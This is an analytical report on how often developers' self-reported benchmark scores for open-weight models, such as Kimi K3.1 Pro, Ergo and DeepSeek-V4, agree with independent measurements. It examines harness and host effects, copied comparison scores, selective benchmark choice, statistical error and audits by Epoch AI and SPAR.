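# How often self-reported reliability claims in open model releases survive independent checks

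## What open model releases claim and who checks them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that training produces, a trillion or more in the largest models, and they are enough to run the model with some widely available software. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and keep using it whatever the developer does next. "Open" usually means no more than that. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe, the account of what went into training.

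The best open models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Businesses build on such models, and on the day of release most of what they know about them comes from tests the developer ran and published. This report calls those results self-reported scores, and calls results for the same model from anyone else independent scores. It covers how often the two agree and how much a reader can conclude when they do.

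### What comes with a release

A release usually consists of an announcement, the weights, a model card and a technical report, which often arrive weeks apart. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in a blog post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, on 23 October 2026. In the post, Moonshot charted the model's results on fourteen tests and promised to release the weights by 4 November. In the meantime, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and its API, which lets other programs send questions to a model on the company's servers.

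Outsiders can do some checking before a model's weights are released. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis on the day of the announcement, so *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) slightly overstates the problem in saying that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. But an outsider who tests a model on the developer's servers can't tell whether it is the same model that the developer will later release.

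Developers publish a model's weights as files on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, alongside a page called the model card. The cards for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo include a licence and instructions for running the model with different software. A good card also gives the test conditions, which anyone repeating the tests needs to know. The footnotes to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5*, the card for an earlier model, list how long answers could run (up to 96,000 tokens, or word fragments), how many runs were averaged (32 for two mathematics contests, 8 for a science test) and which competitors' scores the company measured itself.

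The technical report explains in detail how the developer built, trained and evaluated the model, and it can be published last. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3's results in July 2026, it left the details of its evaluations for the later technical report.

### What developers claim

Most published figures are claims about task accuracy, for example that a model completes 65.7% of the tasks in a programming test. Claims about truthfulness concern how often a model states something false or unsupported (hallucination). Claims about safety mostly concern how often a model refuses to help with something harmful. A developer may also claim to have reduced a dangerous skill, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Such claims matter more for open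 models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

Developers also claim "state of the art" results, meaning the best so far within some class of models. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses the phrase in its abstract. The strength of such a claim depends on how the developer defines the class. Amazon (2026) announced that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reports, and first or second among all the open-weight models in its comparison. Three of the seven tests appear to be Amazon's own. The German site KIberblick points out in *Amazon Ergo* (2026) that the comparison leaves out DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers. The omission weakens the claim about all open-weight models but doesn't affect the one about American models.

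Developers don't have to make claims about every subject. The twelve rows in Amazon's results table for Ergo cover coding, science and office work, but not truthfulness or refusal.

### The parts of a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each.

The *harness* is the software, with its settings, that gives the model questions and tools and collects its answers. The research institute Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness, which it calls the "scaffold", moved one Kimi model's result on a test of fixing software bugs by up to 15%.

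A program can easily mark some answers, such as a letter from A to D. Free-text answers need a *judge*, which is usually a second model and occasionally a person. In SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a second language model judges whether each answer is right.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, or in material the model can look up during the test. A model with web access might find the benchmark's answers online. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face while testing Kimi K2.5 on one exam, presumably to prevent this.

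The remedy for contamination is a *held-out test*, whose questions the developer could not have seen before release. Amazon uses the term for its in-house tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. That precaution is useful but weaker than a test the developer has never seen, because Amazon had the questions all along and could track its model's progress on them.

A *matched pair* is a self-reported and an independent score for the same model on the same version of the same benchmark, and the *gap* is the self-reported score minus the independent one. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which the model must complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Amazon ran the same model on the same benchmark for its Ergo announcement and got 63.3%. The gap is 65.7 − 63.3 = +2.4 percentage points, positive because the developer's score is higher.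 A difference that small could easily come from the settings or from chance.

That definition specifies the "same version" because a model's score can change when the index does. In October, Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, which combines several tests. By early December, KIberblick was giving the figure as 47. The eight-point drop probably reflects a change in the index rather than in the model. Raschka notes that the tests in the index differ from one version to the next, and used a different index for his own comparison over time.

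### Number, rank and inference

A reliability claim can survive a check in three senses, and it often survives in one but not another. The *number* survives if someone else repeats the test and gets about the same score. The *rank* survives if the models stay in the same order. The *inference* survives if the conclusions people drew from the score also hold on other tests.

Suppose a developer releases Heron, a hypothetical open model that scores 91% on a benchmark of 500 questions about medicines, ahead of four rivals. The developer concludes that Heron answers questions about medicines reliably. A university group downloads the weights, repeats the test and gets 90.6%, which supports the reported score. It then runs the four rivals through the same test harness, and Heron still ranks first. But when the group pays pharmacists to write 500 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, Heron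 scores only 68%, which undermines the developer's conclusion about reliability. This could happen without any dishonesty. The original questions may have entered the training data unnoticed, in which case the 91% accurately measured Heron's performance on those questions but overstated how well it answers new ones.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 2.4 points lower in Amazon's announcement than in Moonshot's, but both companies place it just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

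When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, found that the GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's original announcement a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. The published figures were accurate, but Opus's lead over GPT-4 did not hold against the newer version that customers could buy.

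Chan's example of a failed inference is PaLM, an older Google model. It scored 69.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Google presented it as ahead of all publicly available models on many language tasks. Chan writes that people came to regard PaLM as worse for most purposes once they used the models. The OpenAI model was much better at code and mathematics, and it improved when users asked it to reason step by step, while PaLM often got worse.

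Chan's rule of thumb is that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while headline claims are often misleading. This is one researcher's judgement about closed models in 2024, and he did not count cases. It still suggests that errors are more likely in the conclusions drawn from scores, such as the conclusion that a model is safe to release, than in the scores themselves.

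### Who does the checking

An independent score is only a score from somebody else, and that somebody has interests too.

Epoch AI is a research institute that runs benchmarks and gathers other people's results on a public site. It depends on both its credibility and its funders. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to hosting companies, paid for the usage on its platform in Epoch's study of how test results vary between such companies. Epoch states that it kept full editorial control, and the results partly support this, since several of the faults it lists occurred on requests sent through OpenRouter.

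*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Artificial Analysis as a third-party testing firm. The firm is a business that gains from being quick, and its results for a new model often appear on launch day, when, as Epoch found, the services that run the model tend to have the most bugs. Vectara, another company, publishes a ranking of models by how often they add unsupported statements when summarising a document. It also sells software meant to keep AI answers tied to a customer's documents, so it benefits when buyers worry about hallucination. That interest is a reason to look at how Vectara defines an error, though not a reason to doubt its measurements.

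The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, checks models for the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees NIST, took this as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI may still measure correctly even though the secretary wants that result. Unlike most checkers, it has private benchmarks that no developer can have trained on, but outsiders can't repeat those tests.

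Academic groups have no product to sell, but they need publications, and a famous model failing a new test makes a better paper than a confirmed score. Published academic checks therefore probably contain more failures than checks of a random sample of claims would. Leaderboard operators, who publish rankings of many models, need developers to keep submitting models, which makes it harder for the operators to be strict.

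Rivals also check each other. Amazon published a table of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 63.3%, lower than Moonshot's own figure, and Amazon's Ergo at 46.2%. Amazon had every reason to let Kimi do badly, but its result deserves some extra weight because it shows Kimi beating Amazon's own model.

### Why open weights make checking both easier and harder

The developer of a closed model can change it at any time without changing its name; Chan remarks that OpenAI often updates its models without much notice. Downloaded weights don't change, so separate groups can confirm that they have identical files, test them under conditions they choose, and repeat the tests years later, even if the developer has lost interest.

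Outsiders can check small open models by running them themselves, but large ones are harder to run. Ergo's weights take up 626 gigabytes in the most compressed version and 2.22 terabytes in the fullest, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily outsiders could run the model at first, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. Few academic groups own machines large enough, so most checkers rent access from a hosting company and end up testing the host's service along with the model.

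Epoch AI tested how much scores depend on the host by running several open models through GPQA-Diamond on different hosts, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. The scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch concluded that the choice of host is the biggest source of variation in results for open models. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected requests when they were busy. On Amazon's hosting service, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored the same at its low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, unlike in its regular results, so a careful checker would see smaller differences, though a hurried one might not.

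Settings can distort test results as much as faults can. Epoch notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one most testers would use. Developers know about the problem, and Moonshot AI was working with hosts to align the technical details before the Kimi K3 weights came out.

Readers also can't always tell which version of a model a score belongs to. Ergo comes in three official versions that store weights at different levels of precision, and lower precision can change the answers. Google's staff and outside contributors were still repairing Gemma 4's chat template, the code that lays out a conversation for the model, between May and July 2026, according to a version history of the model's files on a site run by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Someone who downloaded Gemma 4 in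 early May would have been running a slightly different version from someone who downloaded it in late July.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face报告*, cites Hugging Face's own survey, which counted more than 3 million public models on the platform, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. People compress these copies, retrain them or remove their refusals, and many of the copies keep the original's name as part of their own. A score for "Qwen" can't be used in a matched pair until the checker has said which files it came from, who ran them and with what settings.

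## Finding out whether a claim can be checked at all

A claim such as "our model leads in factual knowledge" is too vague to reproduce or refute. The first step in checking it is to rewrite it so that someone else could test it. The rewritten claim has to name the exact model, the benchmark version, the settings, the metric and the comparison models.

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) designed a standard record for test results that has room for most of this, as well as for who ran the test and how they accessed the model. Even items that seem minor can be needed to interpret a score. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The harness can matter even more. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the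 harness.

### One claim written out

DeepSeek (2026) released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 with a long technical report. In it, the company writes that the model outperforms "all existing open-source baselines by a margin of 20 absolute percentage points" on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

In testable form, the claim is that the preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, answers 57.9% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 38.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 36.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The claimed 20-point lead over "all existing" open models is based on a comparison with only these two, and the lead over the better one is 19.8 points.

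| Item | What DeepSeek gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview version, "Max" effort | Nothing important |
| Benchmark | SimpleQA-Verified in the results, plain SimpleQA in the opening summary | Nothing, for a reader who notices the difference |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, context window of 384K tokens | The prompt (the report has templates for mathematics only) |
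| Metric | Share correct at the first attempt | The judge, the number of runs, any margin of error |
| Comparison models | GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, both in "Thinking" mode | Who ran them, and with what settings |

The missing judge is probably the most serious gap, because the answers are free text and a stricter judge would lower the scores. The number of runs matters too, because temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 1.0 the model can answer the same question differently each time.

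DeepSeek did state the effort setting, and the score depends on it. At "High", one step below "Max", the same model scores 46.2%, and its lead over GLM-5.1 shrinks from 19.8 points to 8.1. A tester who overlooked the setting might conclude that DeepSeek had exaggerated.

DeepSeek left some of its rivals' results blank because their services were too busy to respond. This suggests that DeepSeek ran at least some of the tests itself, but it doesn't mark which ones. An outsider could still run all three models with a judge of their own choosing, but that would test a slightly different claim, and they would struggle to explain a different result.

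Outsiders can't test some of DeepSeek's other claims. The company reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67% of an internal coding test that it built from its own engineers' work, approaching Claude Opus 4.5 at 70%. The test has 30 tasks, so the scores amount to about 20 tasks against 21.

### How many results anyone could repeat

The SimpleQA-Verified claim is detailed by the standards of the field. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, open and closed, on 635 benchmarks. They took the results from the database behind Every Eval Ever, which gathers them from leaderboards, software logs and volunteers. The database is large but incomplete, and it leans towards English-language tests and the biggest models.

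The researchers checked whether the record for each combination of model, benchmark and metric included the temperature setting and the maximum answer length. For agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, they also looked for the harness and the evaluation plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one required item.

A record can meet this low standard without including a prompt, a judge or the number of runs, so even the remaining 3.5% may not have enough detail for a faithful repeat.

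Developers' records were the least complete. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. That zero probably overstates the problem, because a blank may mean only that nobody copied a published setting from a footnote into the database. DeepSeek publishes its temperature, for example, and Moonshot's card for Kimi K2.5 gives the maximum answer length. But anyone who relies on the database instead of searching each developer's documents will find almost none of the developers' settings.

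Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. That party is usually an outsider, because leaderboard operators test hundreds of models whose developers never published a score on that benchmark. The figure therefore doesn't show that almost nobody checks developers' claims. The share of pairs with results only from the developer is highest for agentic tests, at 15.1%, and is 12.5% for general tests.

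The share of developers' own scores that also have an independent score is a more useful measure. The audit doesn't give an overall figure, but it does give the counts for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Of the 401 models with an MMLU-Pro score, 383 had only outside results, 6 had only the developer's and 12 had both. Outsiders had therefore tested 12 of the 18 models for which the developer reported a score. That two-thirds share is probably higher than usual, because MMLU-Pro is one of the most popular benchmarks.

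### Two figures for disagreement

Where several parties had reported scores for the same model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement if the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores disagreed in 7.2% of the multi-party pairs and in 94 of 181 "multi-organization metric groups" (51.9%).

These figures have very different denominators, although the paper presents them as equivalent. The multi-party pairs are 1.8% of all pairs, or about 900. Most of them seem to have no two scores on the same metric, so they enlarge the denominator but could never have counted as disagreements. The 181 groups are those where at least two organisations had comparable scores. The 51.9% figure is the relevant one for judging how often a second measurement lands close to the first.

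This figure still doesn't measure how often developers' numbers fail, because a disagreement may not involve the developer. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether such disagreements count. Its formula sorts parties by their relationship to the developer, which would exclude a disagreement between two outsiders. But its example is a disagreement between two outsiders. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, and neither made the model. So the audit doesn't establish how many of the 94 disagreements were between a developer and an independent tester.

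Some of the disagreements may not be real. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and a gap of 41 points looks more like scores from two sizes than two measurements of the same model. The software that matched different spellings of benchmark names was right in 77.4% of a hand-checked sample, and a wrong match can make scores from two different tests look like conflicting scores on one test. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, a difference of ten answers is enough to cross it.

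Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

### Copied comparison scores

A claim about rank depends on the rivals' scores as much as on the developer's own. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined where those scores come from in 40 technical reports for open-weight models, dated 2020 to 2026. He drew the reports at random, within bands of years, from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library. Models with no linked paper, which are likely to be the worst documented, could not be selected.

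Eight of the 40 developers re-ran the rival models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In the remaining ten reports, including DeepSeek-V4's, the coding found no statement about whether the developer had copied scores. Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately. They had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script then looked up in the text. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements. No person had checked the results when Türkoğlu published them. The first two models agreed on 82% to 93% of reports for these three questions, so the counts could be off by a few, but probably not by enough to change the overall pattern.

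Copying a competitor's score from another source can change which model appears better. Suppose a developer tests a new model with its own harness and gets 55 on MMLU. The model appears to beat LLaMA 65B if the developer copies the LLaMA score of 48.8, but to lose if the developer copies the score of 63.7. Both LLaMA scores are genuine, but the comparison is informative only if the harnesses match. Copied scores can also be out of date, as they were when Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's year-old figures for GPT-4.

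Re-running isn't a complete remedy, because a developer has little reason to find the settings that suit a competitor's model, whereas the competitor's own published score usually reflects some effort to make the model do well. The fairest table would probably include both scores and label each one. Türkoğlu similarly asks developers to re-run the comparison models and mark any scores they copied. The French company Mistral did the first of these in 2023, when it ran every comparison model for Mistral 7B through its own tests. Copying is sometimes the only option, but it is easy to label a copied score.

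### Which benchmarks developers show

A developer can document every score properly and still mislead by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose two models each lead on ten of 20 benchmarks, and one developer publishes only the ten that its model wins. Independent checks will confirm each published score and the order of the two models on each test, but all 20 results together will not support the conclusion that the developer's model is better.

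Outsiders rarely see the results that a developer leaves out, so the evidence on selective reporting is indirect. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025, about three quarters of which had open weights. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Two announcements may therefore share few benchmarks or none.

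Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The label probably affects what readers conclude from the score.

During the year, fewer announcements included tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, while more included agentic tests. This has innocent explanations, since models were running out of room to improve on the older tests and companies were starting to sell agents. But it moves developers' claims towards the area where they are hardest to check. Reuel and colleagues found the developer to be the only source more often for agentic tests than for any other kind, and every agentic result in their audit lacked the evaluation's plan and limits.

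Developers also increasingly write the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and used on its own models, more than half of them published in 2025. These findings don't prove that developers hid bad results, because the study covers only announcements, and a score missing from a blog post may well be in the model card.

### The shortage of safety claims

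Safety looks like the exception in the Evaluation Cards audit, with developers the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results, far below the share for agentic tests. One reason is that outsiders do a lot of this work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources of social-impact evaluations published after a model's release, and 211 of them came entirely from third parties.

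The other likely reason is that developers publish few safety scores. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmark among the 231 in the announcements, and the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4 don't include one either. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that independent testers have confirmed developers' safety claims.

Model cards often discuss safety in a form that nobody can test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Many of those sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test, the failures it found or the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. The amount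 written about safety and permitted uses depended mostly on the developer rather than the model's popularity, with Meta and Google tending to write more than Alibaba's Qwen team.

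## Running the same test again

Once a claim is specific enough, an outsider can run the same test. The checker obtains the model, copies the developer's settings, chooses a harness, runs the test several times and compares the average score with the published one, allowing for chance. Any of these steps can change the result by more than the difference between the two scores, so a careless check can make an honest developer look dishonest.

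### Getting the same model

The cleanest method is to download the official weights and run them locally. A checker who rents access instead should first check whether the host is serving the same model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this. The researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with randomness turned off. They then measured how far each service's word choices differed from those their own reference copy would have made. Three of the five differed noticeably more than the other two. This doesn't prove that those three were serving a worse model, because a different chat template can have the same effect as heavy compression. Still, a score from such a host may not apply to the released model.

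The same model can score very differently on different hosts. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through the AIME 2025 mathematics contest 32 times on each of eleven hosts. Scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% (Willison 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). The lowest score came from a company that sells heavily compressed versions of open models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because it was running old software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used "medium". Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Anyone who tested the model on Azure before the fix might well have blamed OpenAI for the 13-point shortfall.

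*Token Arena* (2026) reports scores of 41.5% to 51.0% for the same model on the same contest across 19 services. Even the highest score is more than 40 points below what most hosts achieved in the Artificial Analysis test. A lower reasoning effort or a tighter limit on answer length probably explains the difference, since hosting faults can't plausibly account for a gap that affects all 19 services.

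### Copying the settings

Developers and testers rarely use the same settings by default. Epoch AI compared four software packages for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. These differences may not matter much for a strong model on a simple test. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

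Settings matter more for small models on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models on three sets of mathematics problems. Changing only the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely words from the model's choices, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores, so a developer and a checker could each choose a reasonable temperature and get different results.

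The limit on output length is easy to get wrong with reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. If the limit cuts the model off, the harness finds no answer and marks the question wrong. Epoch found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and excluded hosts that allowed fewer.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found even larger effects when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break. The open model Qwen3.6 produced that break in the middle of its reasoning, so the software recorded blank answers. Letting the model finish, then removing the reasoning before marking, raised the score by 85.9 points. In another case, too small a token limit lowered a model's score by 81 points.

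These extreme cases are breakdowns, and a checker who reads a few of the raw answers will notice them. Most choices change the score far less. In the same audit, changing the rule that extracts the final answer from the text moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect was 1.3 points.

Developers don't follow a common test protocol. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks for *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), and had to remove 38 of the benchmarks because of conflicting test protocols.

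### Choosing the harness

Checkers can find out whether a reported number is reproducible by using the developer's own harness. They learn more about how models rank by running them all through one standard harness, but a model may score lower that way if its developer used a harness tailored to it. The choice of harness matters most on agentic tests. Epoch reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, by up to 11%. The set of tasks can also change. OpenAI ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues.

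Even on plain mathematics questions, changing the harness can affect one model's score but not another's. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two popular harnesses with everything else fixed. The first model scored 26.6% on both harnesses, while the second scored 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. Moving the same test to a different computer cluster changed one model's score by up to 8 points.

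Rankings change less than scores do when the models are far apart. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured the effect of the inference engine, the program that runs the weights. Switching engines often moved accuracy by several points, but the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. Berriche and colleagues found much larger changes in rank. Under their standard harness, nine of ten models shifted by at least three places on at least one of eight benchmarks. But their harness changed many settings at once and fixed outright faults, and testing on eight benchmarks gave each model more chances to shift.

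Using the same harness as the original test doesn't guarantee the same result. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite that publishes each model's individual answers, and compared the scores question by question. They couldn't compare scores on one benchmark because a change in the order of the data had led the same recipe to select different examples. On another, the official record for the open model Pythia consisted of empty answers with scores of zero, whereas the re-run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores matched, as expected from random variation in the answers. Neither set of scores came from a developer with a model to promote, so some disagreement would remain even if nobody exaggerated.

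### Repeating the run and allowing for chance

Suppose a model answers 75% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone moves a score, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Here that means about 6 points. A check with this error bar would detect a 6-point exaggeration in the developer's figure only about half the time, and a 3-point exaggeration about one time in six. Detecting a 2-point exaggeration four times out of five would take nearly 3,700 questions, and few benchmarks are that long.

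The 3.1 points include variation from the choice of the 198 questions and from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. When a developer and a checker use the same questions, the first source largely cancels out when they compare scores. The second remains, but repeated runs reduce it. A checker with access to the developer's individual answers could therefore detect a smaller gap than the simple formula implies.

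On short tests, scores vary widely between runs. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and saw scores vary by up to 15 points when only the random seed (the starting point for the model's random choices) differed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its R1-Distill models, but some other developers in their survey used only one.

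Agentic tests have the same problem, and each run costs more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require outside tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of the spread came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. A developer who ran this test once could honestly publish a score 7 points above the average. Readers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the developer had done that or had misled them by publishing the best of several runs.

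### Eight models on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI made the most direct check of large developers' numbers by comparing their published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own results. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided each gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score to get a z-value, and looked for values beyond 1.96 in either direction. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

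| Model | Weights | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
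| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 | Open | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Open | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the eight gaps is significant, and the average is +0.7 points. Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

Mistral's row doesn't belong in a study of self-reported scores because the company hadn't published a GPQA result for this model. Epoch instead used a figure from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, the average gap is +1.1 points. The three remaining open-weight models average +1.0, and nearly all of that comes from Llama 4 Maverick.

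Each test is weak on its own, since a gap of exactly 5 points would not have been statistically significant for six of the eight models. The average gap across all eight is more informative. If the errors are independent, it has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Developers might have overstated their GPQA-Diamond scores by a point or two on average, but probably not by five.

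That conclusion depends on Epoch's own scores being unbiased, which Epoch lists as an assumption. There is some reason to doubt this for open models. Epoch says that testers who rely on outside hosts have to experiment, trying to replicate known scores, until they are satisfied that the host has set up the model correctly. This is sensible because hosts often get the setup wrong. But testers have more reason to look for a fault when their score is low than when it matches the developer's, so some of the agreement may come from this way of testing.

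The sample is also narrow: eight well-known developers, one model each, and a multiple-choice test that is unusually easy to set up.

### 194 matched pairs

A broader study by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, found a larger gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that across 194 matched pairs, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference between American and Chinese developers was not significant.

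According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue combined three existing collections of scores rather than running tests himself: Artificial Analysis's own measurements, Epoch's database, and LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores from developers' papers and announcements. The same model often has a different name in each collection, so he used a language model to group the names, then re-examined the doubtful matches in three more passes. He did the same for benchmarks. Each pair of scores was then checked to see whether both came from the same model, benchmark version and test method. Very few scores had a match in another collection, and only 15 benchmarks had enough matches for cross-checking.

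The method check is the weak point. Donahue graded the pairs gold, silver or bronze, with bronze meaning that the two scores came from explicitly different methods. He discarded pairs with a different model or benchmark, but not bronze ones. Elsewhere on the same page, the verified pairs are described as having passed all three checks, so it is unclear how many of the 194 are bronze. In any bronze pair, the gap between the scores would reflect the different settings as well as any exaggeration.

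Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include matching that is biased towards reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. The site refers readers to a full paper for the complete list.

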